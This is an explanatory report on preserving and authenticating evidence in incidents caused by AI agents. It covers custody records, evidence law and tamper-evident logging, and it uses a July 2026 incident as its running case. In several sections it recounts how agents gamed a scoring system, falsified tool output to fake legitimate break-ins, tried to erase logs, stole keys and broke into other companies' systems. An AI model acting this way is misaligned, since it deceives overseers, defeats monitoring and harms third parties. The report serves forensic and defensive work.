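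4. Hash each copy immediately. RFC 3227 suggests a program that uses the hash function SHA-1, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. SHA-256 is safer.
5. Transfer the copy, and have the recipient calculate the hash again.
6. Examine a second copy and leave the first alone, since merely opening files can change their recorded access times.
7. Document every step as it happens, in signed and dated notes. The person who collected the evidence may have to testify about it years later.

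Brezinski and Killalea advise collecting first and analyzing later when there isn't time for both. This advice is sound but hard to follow during an attack, because responders need some analysis to know what to collect. They can reduce the risk of missing evidence by collecting more than seems necessary.

### The shortest-lived evidence first

RFC 3227 gives an example collection order that starts with the processor and memory, followed by temporary files, the disk, and then logs on other machines. When the investigation concerns an agent, investigators should collect some outside logs before the disk. A's disk will probably still be there next week, but a log at B or at the model provider may expire on a schedule that A doesn't control.

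| Order | Evidence | How it disappears | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | The agent's context and the running sandbox | The harness condenses the history, or B deletes the sandbox | Pause the harness and take a snapshot of the sandbox, including its memory |
| **2** | Temporary credentials | They expire, and the server that issued them may delete its record of them | Save each credential's identifier, its issuer and the run that used it |
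| **3** | Logs at the model provider, B and other outside services | Scheduled deletion | Ask each company in writing to suspend deletion |
| **4** | Stored transcripts, settings and other files | Overwriting, or cleanup when a program restarts | Copy the disk before restarting anything |

One person can send the written requests while another takes the snapshot. In *When the AI lies to its own logs*, Fortuna says, without giving a source, that much of this data lasts seven to thirty days, and points out that it may expire while lawyers are still working out the scope of a case. Fortuna also recommends saving retrieval logs, which record which stored documents a search tool fetched for the agent. Investigators used to ordinary break-ins could easily overlook these logs.

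Pausing the harness stops the model from choosing new actions, but it doesn't stop programs the model has already started. The script that OpenAI's agents put on Hugging Face's workers would have kept running even if OpenAI had paused every agent. Investigators have to find and copy such programs separately, on whichever company's machines are running them.

Disconnecting a machine from the network can destroy evidence. Brezinski and Killalea warn that some malicious programs wipe a machine when they lose their connection. An agent could do the same without any such program, because it can notice the failed connection and respond to it. It is therefore better to pause the agent before disconnecting it, unless it is doing damage that must be stopped immediately.

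Investigators should copy the paused agent's context before they question the agent. Their question and its answer would be added to the text they want to preserve and, if the run has been long, could cause the harness to condense the rest.

### What a shutdown or rebuild destroys

Shutting down a machine clears its memory, including the list of running programs, the open connections and any decrypted text or keys. An intruder may also have altered the shutdown routine to delete files. Rebuilding the machine also replaces the disk contents. Restarting a container can erase both memory and disk contents, because the container often starts from a clean image.

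OpenAI saved some of this evidence on July 5, 2026, when it preserved the storage of its compromised Artifactory server before bringing a rebuilt one online. The agents' notes and plug-ins should have survived in that storage. OpenAI doesn't mention copying the server's memory, which might have shown what the plug-ins were doing. Some of the memory's contents may already have been lost when the server failed the night before.

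The attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure two weeks later shows how little time there can be to preserve evidence. At 16:35 on July 19, agents created a pod with high privileges in OpenAI's cloud environment, and shortly afterward a second pod mounted a copy of a machine's disk. OpenAI's timeline lists the deletion of agent-created pods and storage volumes at 17:11. Responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, so the agents probably deleted them. Anyone who arrived after the deletion would have had to rely on logs kept outside the pods.

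During the response, OpenAI's staff terminated six pods that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents used for messages. They also reimaged compromised machines, replacing the contents of their disks with a clean system. Disabling a repository can leave its files in place, but terminating a pod or reimaging a machine usually destroys local evidence unless somebody copies it first. OpenAI doesn't specify whether anybody made copies.

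The company stopped all use of the internal research model on July 25 and isolated the saved versions in restricted storage. Deleting them would have been a surer way to prevent another incident, but then nobody could have rerun the agents to test what caused this one.

### An export instead of a disk

An investigator who has a company's own machine can copy the disk, search it for deleted entries and check when each file changed. A cloud company will rarely hand over a disk, because the same disk may hold other customers' data. Instead, it queries its log database and sends the result as an export. The investigator then depends on the cloud company's account of how it made the export.

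A hash can reveal only changes made to the export after B calculates it. If B's query left out half the connections, the hash will still match. B can also run the same query twice and get different hashes if late entries arrive, old ones expire or the software writes the rows in a different order. C should therefore keep the first export even if B later sends a better one.

C can check part of B's export against its own log. If C logged connections from B's gateway during the period, the export should include them. This check won't reveal gaps in records of events that only B could see, such as the sandbox starting.

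Brezinski and Killalea say that evidence should tell the whole story, not just one party's perspective. No single export can do that when several companies are involved. After the July intrusion, OpenAI could preserve the public files in the account at Organization 1, but Organization 1 would normally hold the record of who had logged in to that account. If Hugging Face hashed the logs it retrieved from the Modal customer's sandbox, the hash can't rule out earlier changes by the agents.

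The contents list of ISO/IEC (2016), the European edition of 27037, includes an annex on the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. For a log export, the sender should supply at least the information below, shown with invented entries for B's record of its connections to C's storage.

| Item | B's entry | What would be in doubt without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | All connections from sandbox `b-5512` to C's storage | Whether B searched for the right thing |
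| **Time range** | May 11, 14:00:00 to 14:10:00 | Whether the activity began earlier or continued later |
| **Time zone and clock error** | UTC; clock 0.4 seconds fast | Which of C's entries match |
| **Filters** | Internal machine names removed | Whether a blank field was blank in the original |
| **Software version** | Log exporter 3.2 | Whether a known bug affected the file |
| **Number of rows** | 12 | Whether the download was cut short |
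| **Hash** | SHA-256, `9c41…e07a` | Whether anybody changed the file later |
| **Responsible person** | R. Osei, B's log engineer | Who can explain the file or certify it |

Two organizations' logs can have different numbers of rows and both be correct. B logged 12 connections and C logged 500 requests, but one connection can carry many requests.

B should also describe any conversion. Opening and saving the file in a spreadsheet program may drop leading zeros from account numbers or round long identifiers, and C often needs those values as join keys.

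### A custody record for one file

According to Brezinski and Killalea, a custody record should cover who discovered and collected the evidence, who handled or examined it, who held it and how they stored it, and how each transfer took place. For B's file, it could be as short as this:

| Time (UTC) | Person | Action | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12, 09:10 | R. Osei, B | Exported 12 rows to `b-5512.csv` and kept the original in B's restricted store | `9c41…e07a` |
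| May 12, 09:25 | R. Osei, B | Sent the file to C by encrypted transfer 8841 and read the hash to M. Lind over the phone | |
| May 12, 09:31 | M. Lind, C | Received the file, checked the hash and saved the file as read-only in C's evidence store | `9c41…e07a` |
| May 12, 09:40 | M. Lind, C | Made a working copy | `9c41…e07a` |
| May 13, 10:00 | T. Varga, C | Began examining the working copy | `9c41…e07a` |

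(A real record would contain all 64 characters of the hash.) Osei gave the hash by phone because anyone able to replace the file in transit might also be able to replace a hash sent with it. A digital signature would serve the same purpose.

If the 09:31 entry is missing, nobody can say when the file reached C or where it was until Lind copied it. But the hash at 09:40 still matches the one Osei calculated, so the contents didn't change in between, and the gap does little harm.

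If nobody had calculated a hash before Varga did on May 13, C could show that the file hadn't changed since then, but not that it was the file B had exported. For nearly 25 hours, anyone with access to the file could have opened it in a text editor and deleted a row. If A challenged the evidence, C would have to ask B to hash its original or export the data again. If B had kept no copy and its log had expired, nobody could determine whether C's file matched the original export.

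### Authentic records can be wrong

In a US federal court, C would first have to show that the file was authentic, meaning that it was what C said it was. C might not have to bring Osei to court to do this. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a record came from an electronic system "that produces an accurate result" (U.S. Courts, *Rule 902. Evidence That Is Self-Authenticating*). *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* (Joseph) explains that Rule 902(14) allows a similar certification for a digital copy of data taken from a device or system. Both rules took effect on December 1, 2017.

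Osei could use the first rule to certify how B's gateway logs connections and how the export reflects that log. The second rule would cover the copying, and the matching hashes would be the natural proof that the copy is accurate. C would also have to notify the other side before trial.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that even when a certification under 902(13) authenticates a record, the other side can still object that its information is unreliable. To show authenticity, a party ordinarily needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is genuine, but to introduce an expert's opinion, it has to persuade the judge that the method is more likely than not reliable.

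| Record | Authentic if | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **B's connection log** | It came from B's gateway and nobody altered it | The gateway's clock was off |
| **A's transcript** | A's harness wrote it during this run | The agent disguised a command or invented a result |
| **A reasoning trace** | The model produced this text | The text doesn't reflect what drove the action |
| **A timeline written by a language model** | The named model produced it from these logs | The model invented a link between two events |

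The timeline raises the hardest legal question. If an expert witness relies on it, the court can examine its reliability under Rule 702, the rule for expert testimony. But an employee at C might instead testify that a language model's analysis of the logs identified A's agent as responsible. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) quotes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's view that the rules have a gap here. He gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, which no rule squarely prevents.

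The committee tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025. It would have applied the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover ordinary software. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced its output.

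The committee decided not to release the new draft for comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving toward shelving the project.

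Even so, the draft's explanatory note is a useful guide for investigators. It suggests that judges consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output. It also suggests they consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether the other side had enough information about how it works. C could answer several of these questions from its own records of how it ran the model. Rule 707 would probably not apply to B's connection log, which was produced by ordinary software and contains no opinion.

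The committee is also holding a second draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve for evidence that generative AI may have fabricated. A party alleging fabrication would first need some evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, even if the item came with a certification. The draft covers text as well as video, so it might apply to a log that an agent had forged. The committee saw no urgent need for the rule, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with such fabrications.

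Courts can cause harm by assuming that a computer's records are accurate, as happened in England and Wales. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial there had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that it had unless there was evidence otherwise. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using figures from its accounting system, Horizon. The figures did come from Horizon, but software faults had made it report shortfalls that didn't exist. Defendants who suspected this needed technical records held by the Post Office and its supplier. A company accused based on B's log could face the same difficulty, so it should ask B for any fault reports on the exact software version that produced the file.

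## Making changes to a log detectable

The hash in a custody record can't show whether anyone changed B's log before the export. Everyone in the A-B-C case could have a reason to change their records. A might want to remove a system prompt that told the agent to use any access it could find. B might want to hide an hour when its logging failed, and C might want to hide how long its key sat in a public file. The agent may also have a motive if it expects someone to grade it on its transcript.

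Whoever controls a disk can overwrite what is on it, so companies can't stop every change to a log. They can build a tamper-evident log, which lets someone who doesn't trust whoever keeps the log detect later edits and deletions. It doesn't protect against entries that were false from the start. In the July 2026 case, investigators found many false entries and no altered ones.

### Falsified records in the July 2026 case

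To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of data meant to prove it had broken into its target. The agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. But they expected the scorer to check their methods, so they wanted their transcripts to show a proper break-in. Agents that had already seen their calculated flag also wanted to erase the record of seeing it. Wijk and colleagues point out that an agent can stage a break-in by tampering only with future logging, but has to change the existing log to remove old evidence.

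The agents learned to falsify new entries. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain tool calls with falsified output. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused immediately returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples they found were small, obvious tests like this. The true number is probably higher, because the automatic search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board, and more careful falsifications would have been harder to spot.

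The researchers found no agent that had managed to change an old entry. Agents often edited or deleted the logs they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism had recorded. Many agents suspected this, and one described a log it could edit as "Not source of truth". Another considered triggering a reset of its container, which would have wiped the latest part of its transcript, but the researchers saw no sign that any agent triggered one on purpose. They still can't rule out a successful edit, partly because their evidence stops at July 13 and agents got further into OpenAI's systems over the following six days.

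OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Read literally, that is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which came from OpenAI and contain false output. The accounts could both be true if OpenAI meant that no agent changed an entry after it was stored, or if the graders and monitors read some other record that captured the real commands, though OpenAI's report doesn't describe one. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen that report before they published and didn't check its claims, so neither document addresses the discrepancy. Until OpenAI explains it, it is safest to read the statement as covering only stored entries.

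A falsified call could mislead a monitor that saw only that call. A monitor that read the whole transcript had a better chance of detecting it, because the agents had to prepare the falsification with earlier tool calls and discussed it openly in their reasoning.

### Linking each record to the one before

Companies can expose edits to old entries with a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the hash before it:

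`h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)`

Here `r_i` is record number *i*, `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, and `||` joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, `h_0`, such as a row of zeros. Sharif's draft format for agent records links the records in much this way.

Suppose A's harness logs three calls, and someone at A later edits the second entry to hide the use of C's key. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

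| | Original record | Stored hash | Record after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | `call-22`: read C's delivery terms | `5d0e` | Unchanged | `5d0e` |
| **2** | `call-23`: ran script with key `7Q4M` | `b71a` | `call-23`: ran script without a key | `20c9` |
| **3** | `call-24`: reported 6.4 days | `e3f8` | Unchanged | `94d2` |

An auditor recalculates the hashes from the top. The first one matches, but the second comes out as `20c9` where the log has `b71a`, so the second record or its stored hash has been changed. If the editor also replaced `b71a` with `20c9`, the mismatch would move to the third record, because its hash depends on the second hash. Deleting the second record or swapping it with the third would also cause a mismatch.

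A broken chain doesn't show what the record used to contain or who changed it, and a disk fault can also break a chain. To recover the original record, A needs a second copy of the log.

The editor can also replace the third hash, which makes the whole chain valid again. An ordinary laptop can calculate more than a million short hashes a second, so rewriting a chain as long as Hugging Face's record of 17,613 actions would take a fraction of a second. The only sign of the edit is that the chain now ends in `94d2` instead of `e3f8`, and only someone who kept the old value can notice. Someone would also need the old value to notice if A cut off the end of the log, because the first two records form a valid chain by themselves.

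A therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider before anyone alters the log. This takes little effort and reveals almost nothing, because the outsider receives 32 bytes and never sees the log. The timestamping company Surety began printing such a hash in the *New York Times* in 1995, which put a copy in thousands of homes and libraries.

An intruder can still rewrite anything logged since the last outside copy undetected. The pods that agents created in OpenAI's cloud environment on July 19 were gone within 36 minutes. An intruder that fast could arrive, rewrite the log and leave between two hourly copies. Sending a hash every minute would shorten that window to one minute, and the hashes would total only 46 kilobytes a day.

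Signing each entry helps against an agent that doesn't have the signing key, but A has the key and can sign a rewritten log. Agents can also steal keys, as they did with the Artifactory server's token-signing key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to limit the damage. The logging machine protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces that key with a hash of it and erases the original. An intruder who takes over at entry 500 can forge everything from there on but can't work backward to the key for entry 499. A separate machine keeps the first key and can use it to check the whole log. Anyone who has that first key can also forge the whole log, so A shouldn't keep it if the aim is to convince C.

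### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

A hash chain is an inefficient way for A to prove a single record to C. If C has only the latest hash, A must send C that record and every record after it so that C can recalculate the chain, and those later records may contain other customers' data. A could chain the records' hashes instead of their text, but proving the first of 17,600 records would still mean sending the 17,599 later hashes, or about 563 kilobytes.

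A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, needs far fewer. For four records, A's software builds it like this:

1. Hash each record to get L1, L2, L3 and L4.
2. Hash those in pairs, so that P = H(L1 || L2) and Q = H(L3 || L4).
3. Hash the results together to get the root, R = H(P || Q).

A gives C the root, R. If A later wants to prove that record 3 was in the log, it sends C the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes L4 and P. C hashes record 3 to get L3, combines it with L4 to get Q, combines P with Q, and checks that the result is R. If A adds a random value to each record before hashing it, C can't use L4 to test guesses about record 4, even if that record is short.

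Each time the log doubles in size, an inclusion proof grows by one hash. A proof for a log of 17,600 entries needs at most 15 hashes, because 17,600 lies between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768). A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes up at most 480 bytes.

The best-known use of these proofs is on the web, where sites prove their identity with certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created at least 531 false certificates. Fox-IT (2012), the security company that investigated, reports in *Black Tulip* that DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers the intruder had compromised, and that somebody had tampered with the logs. The investigators therefore couldn't treat the absence of suspicious entries as evidence that nothing had happened.

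*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes a system in which certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and each log's operator regularly signs the current root. Browsers including Chrome and Safari reject new public certificates that come without evidence of logging. A false certificate can still get into a log, but the owner of the affected website can find it there.

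Outsiders also need to know that an operator has only added to its log, which they can check with a consistency proof. Suppose the four-record log above grows to six, and U is the hash of L5 and L6 together. The new root is H(R || U). Anyone who kept the old root R can ask the operator for U, calculate H(R || U), and compare the result with the new root. If the operator had edited record 2 in the meantime, no value of U would make the two match unless the operator could break the hash function. The proof needs a few more hashes if the old log's size isn't a power of two. For a log that has grown to 17,600 records, the proof never needs more than 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

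OpenAI copied the July message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster running the Artifactory server. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, because every attempt they saw failed and the agents had little reason to try, but they can't rule it out. If an outsider had kept a root from July 13, a consistency proof of less than a kilobyte could have shown whether anything from before that date had changed, even with about 20 million entries in that part of the server. But OpenAI would have had to build the tree routinely, because nobody had planned to use that part of the server as evidence.

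An operator can also cheat by keeping two trees, each of which passes every test on its own, and showing one to C and the other to a court. C and the court would discover the fraud by comparing roots, and the operator's signatures on both roots would prove it. A log with only one outside checker lacks this protection.

### Logs that check one another

If C keeps A's root, C can tell whether A has changed its log, but not whether the log was an honest account of their dealings to begin with. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) address this in *PeerReview*, a system for computers that belong to different organizations and don't trust one another. Each computer keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. An exchange between A and C works like this:

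1. A logs the message it is about to send. It signs the new entry's number and hash, and sends the signature along with the message.
2. C checks the signature, logs the message as received, and returns an acknowledgement signed in the same way.
3. A checks the acknowledgement and keeps it.

A and C now each have the other's signed commitment to one version of its log. Other computers, called witnesses, collect these commitments and compare them with the full logs. If A has signed two different hashes for the same entry number, those signed hashes prove that A kept two versions of its log.

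Suppose that A, B and C had all used such a system. The table shows how it would deal with some false accounts.

| False account | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A denies that it sent C a request | C has the request with A's signature |
| C claims that it refused the request | A has C's signed reply containing the rows |
| B denies that it started a sandbox for A | A has B's signed acknowledgement of the order |
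| A and B both deny that the sandbox existed | None, unless the sandbox also exchanged signed messages with somebody else |

C could also refuse to acknowledge a message, so that A has no proof of delivery. In PeerReview, A can then give the message to the witnesses, who pass it on to C. While C stays silent, the witnesses suspect it but don't treat it as proven dishonest, because its network might be down.

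PeerReview's witnesses rerun a computer's software on its logged inputs and check that it produces the same outputs. This check doesn't fully suit agents because a language model may produce different outputs from the same inputs. Witnesses could instead treat the model's recorded replies as inputs and check only that the harness carried out the actions specified in them. This would detect a harness that deviated from the replies, but it wouldn't explain why the model produced them.

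An agent can also bypass the system. In the original A-B-C case, C's storage accepted the employee's key without any signature from A. B's gateway, which the agent can't reach, could sign a record of each connection, but not of the encrypted traffic's contents.

The July agents faced a version of this problem because anyone could post on the message board under any name. At about 07:00 on July 13, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. Agents then began publishing public keys and signing important messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 had posted keys and the board contained 429 signed messages, according to Wijk and colleagues. Some agents checked the signatures, but at least one followed a signed message without checking its signature.

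Signatures would let investigators match records more reliably than names would, because a signature shows that whoever wrote the message had a particular private key. It wouldn't prove which run wrote the message, since only an agent's own first claim tied a key to it, and agents that shared stolen credentials so freely could have shared keys too.

### Signed receipts from an outside service

PeerReview works among organizations that expect to deal with one another. Before the agent found C's key, A was only a customer of C, so the two companies would have had no reason to exchange hashes. Each could instead have stored its hashes with a neutral service.

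The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group has designed an architecture for such transparency services. To use one, A would sign a statement such as "the log of `run-0417` had this root at 15:00" and submit it. The service would check the signature and whether the statement meets its acceptance rules, add the statement to a Merkle tree, and return a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature over the tree's root. A keeps the receipt with the log, and C can check the receipt months later with the service's public key, even if the service is offline.

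By the end of 2025, IETF working groups had finished drafts of the architecture and a common receipt format and submitted both for approval as standards. The interface through which software would submit statements was at an earlier stage. This work has more standing than the individual drafts on agent records by Sharif and by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, because working groups adopted and reviewed it. Birkholz also co-wrote the architecture. The architecture's working group had software supply chains in mind, where a typical statement might list a program's components. A statement can have any content, so it could hold the root of an agent's log, but operators would still have to agree on what to register and how often.

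A receipt shows that A had committed to a particular log by the time the service registered it. It doesn't show when the events in the log happened, or that A registered only one version. A could register two logs for `run-0417`, one with the key and one without, and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, C needs a way to list every statement A has registered for that run. C also has to trust the service not to keep two trees, or rely on other people to compare its roots.

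### Entries that were false or never written

Even if OpenAI had chained every entry in its transcripts, sent out a hash each minute and collected receipts, the falsified output would have passed every check, because the logging software accurately recorded the "SPOOFTEST" it received. A reader who took "tamper-evident" to mean "true" might even have trusted the entry more because of the receipts.

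An intact log also doesn't prove that every event was recorded. If A's harness gives each call a sequence number before running it, a jump from 23 to 25 reveals a missing entry. But an event that never received a number, such as one of the script's 500 requests to C, leaves no gap. A period without entries can mean that the agent was idle or that logging had stopped. A can distinguish the two by having the harness write an entry at regular intervals even when nothing happens. One July agent did something similar when it posted automatic updates to the message board so that other agents could tell from the last update when its container had reset.

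An independent record gives a better measure of what is missing. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For six more they found the agent but not the action, in some cases because a reset had erased that part of the transcript or the transcript ended too early. They could not trace the last message at all. They estimated from this that their transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Hashes held by an outsider would also have exposed the resets, because the shortened transcript could no longer produce a hash the outsider already had.

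The most useful protection is to write the log somewhere the agent can't reach. In July this prevented edits to that log, since the agents could change only their local logs. But they could also interfere with the software that ran their commands and returned the output, so they could feed false results into a log they couldn't edit. Developers need to put that software out of the agent's reach too, or use a separate recorder outside the sandbox to log which programs actually ran.

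Along these lines, OpenAI is adding sensors on the host machines and a common baseline of monitoring for accounts, networks and the systems that manage its clusters. Its new design assumes that agents may take over an individual machine, so it puts separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster. The published plan doesn't mention hash chains or giving hashes to outsiders. These could settle questions such as whether agents edited anything between July 13 and July 19, though they would not have stopped the intrusion.

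Special hardware can protect the signing key. Many computers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that can sign data without releasing its private key to the rest of the machine. The chip also builds a hash chain of the software the computer loads at startup, using essentially the formula above. A could use this chain to show C that the machine had started with an unmodified copy of the logging program, but not that nobody took over the program later. If someone did, the chip would sign any false entries the program sent it. Such hardware can also fail. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) extracted the keys that SGX, a protected area inside Intel processors, used to certify software.

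Another organization's log can serve as an independent check. Investigators should first establish that the agent never controlled the system that wrote that log, because the July agents broke into a second company too.

Outside investigators also need to know whether the company that supplies the records has altered them. OpenAI assured Wijk and colleagues that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they noticed no sign that it had. If OpenAI had registered a hash of each transcript as the run ended, they could have checked this themselves. With a list of all the registered runs, they would also have known how many transcripts existed and could have asked about any they hadn't received.

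## Who gets to see the records: joint, outside and uncooperative investigations

OpenAI decided which transcripts Wijk and colleagues could read, for how long, and how many of the agents' thoughts they could quote. Platformer pointed out that no US rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail, and that letting outside researchers in was also voluntary. Investigators need the records to match logs and test causes, but each company involved has its own reasons to hold some back.

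### How companies investigate together

In the A-B-C case, the investigation starts at C, which knows only a network address belonging to B. C would write to B's security team. Many companies publish contact details for theirs in a standard file called security.txt. The first message should contain the address, the times in UTC, and a request to suspend deletion of records. B can look up the customer but will usually refuse to name A without A's consent or a court order. B can still forward the message to A that day, which may save A's records before C knows who A is.

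Companies tend to learn little from first contact, because neither knows whether the other is a fellow victim or the culprit. When OpenAI approached Hugging Face on July 17, it asked as a customer about its own data, and the two didn't compare credentials until three days later. C could learn more by asking about one specific value, such as the hash of the stolen key.

Security teams usually label what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The recipient of a RED message can't share it further. AMBER+STRICT allows sharing with colleagues who need to know, and AMBER also allows sharing with the organization's clients. GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, and CLEAR sets no limit. The labels save teams the time of negotiating over each message, but an overly strict label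 can block a search. If C marks the key's identifier RED, its contact at A can't pass it to the engineer who can search the transcripts.

These markings have no legal force of their own, so companies often sign a confidentiality agreement before exchanging raw logs. A could then send C part of a transcript that also mentions A's other suppliers. But the agreement could stop C from saying publicly that A's account is wrong, unless C keeps the right to publish findings from its own records.

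Lawyers usually join an investigation early. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts it retained to assist its lawyers. In the US, the law can protect work done for legal advice or an expected lawsuit from disclosure. Engineers can then speculate in writing without worrying that a wrong guess will turn up in court. But the same protection can let a company withhold an unwelcome expert opinion, so the public might never find out if CrowdStrike disagreed with OpenAI. A company can't protect existing records, such as logs, just by giving them to its lawyers.

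This protection can fail. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its data breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. Some lawyers have since advised forensic firms to write less down, which makes it harder for others to learn from an incident.

The police can demand account records that a victim can't get. By the time OpenAI realized that its models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also communicated with law enforcement. But the police may ask a company to delay publication, and they rarely share what they learn from others. Formal requests for evidence held abroad can take months.

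Eventually the companies need a common timeline. It should show whose log each entry came from, the original time and any clock correction, and it should keep entries that disagree. OpenAI and Hugging Face published separate timelines, so readers could see that they differed by seven and a half hours on when the agents first had root access to the Modal customer's sandbox. A single agreed version might have hidden that. The two accounts still aren't fully independent, since OpenAI wrote on July 28 that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

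OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its program for trusted cybersecurity users and included a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive in its announcement of the incident. Such goodwill between partners speeds up an investigation, but gives the victim a reason to raise disagreements privately.

### METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

The inquiry by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt is the best available test of what outsiders can learn when the operator lets them in. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

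OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which began on the evening of July 29 and ended on July 31. Wijk and colleagues started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, so the full set contained only about 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

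On August 3 the investigators asked OpenAI for broader data. OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantial extra time, and invited them back to work with the existing data. During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, they measured how much was missing. Of 100 messages drawn at random from the board, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and could trace three, or 20 percent, though with so few messages the true figure could have been anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, traced 25 percent of them, and estimated coverage at roughly 30 percent after allowing for missed matches.

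So for two visits, the outsiders had worked with less than a third of the relevant activity, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, had chosen which part. It had found those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. Such a search can easily miss agents that helped in less obvious ways.

For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI used a simpler rule and collected every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the main message board's location and the letters its messages began with. There were 1,196, of which 1,074 came from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier transcripts, the researchers had about 1,300, covering a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. An outsider can understand this rule and look for its gaps. For example, it would miss an agent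 that used only another channel, though OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the agents' unauthorized messages on the Artifactory server.

The late data changed the findings. The researchers didn't learn until their third visit that agents had successfully faked the output of some tool calls, and they couldn't follow the agents' large joint projects from beginning to end until then. They would have missed both if they had stopped on July 31, as planned.

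More data also made the researchers more dependent on OpenAI's models. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and the transcripts didn't show when individual actions happened. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the times and do most of the reading, and OpenAI eventually raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and although the researchers didn't catch it lying about what the agents had done, they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

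On July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a list of what outside investigators need. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with what the researchers got.

| Access METR asked for | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
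| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete transcripts for the main board's users, from August 15 |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; training was out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

The internal model is the biggest gap in access. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that had just broken into another company was a sensible first step, but the break-in is a weaker reason for still withholding the model a month later from three supervised researchers who could have used it for reruns.

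The agreed scope was seven questions about events from June 26, when OpenAI says agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory, to July 13, when it says they made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates are reasonable limits for a study of one attack, but they exclude the first message boards in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how training had produced the behavior.

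OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worded or redacted some passages differently for fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

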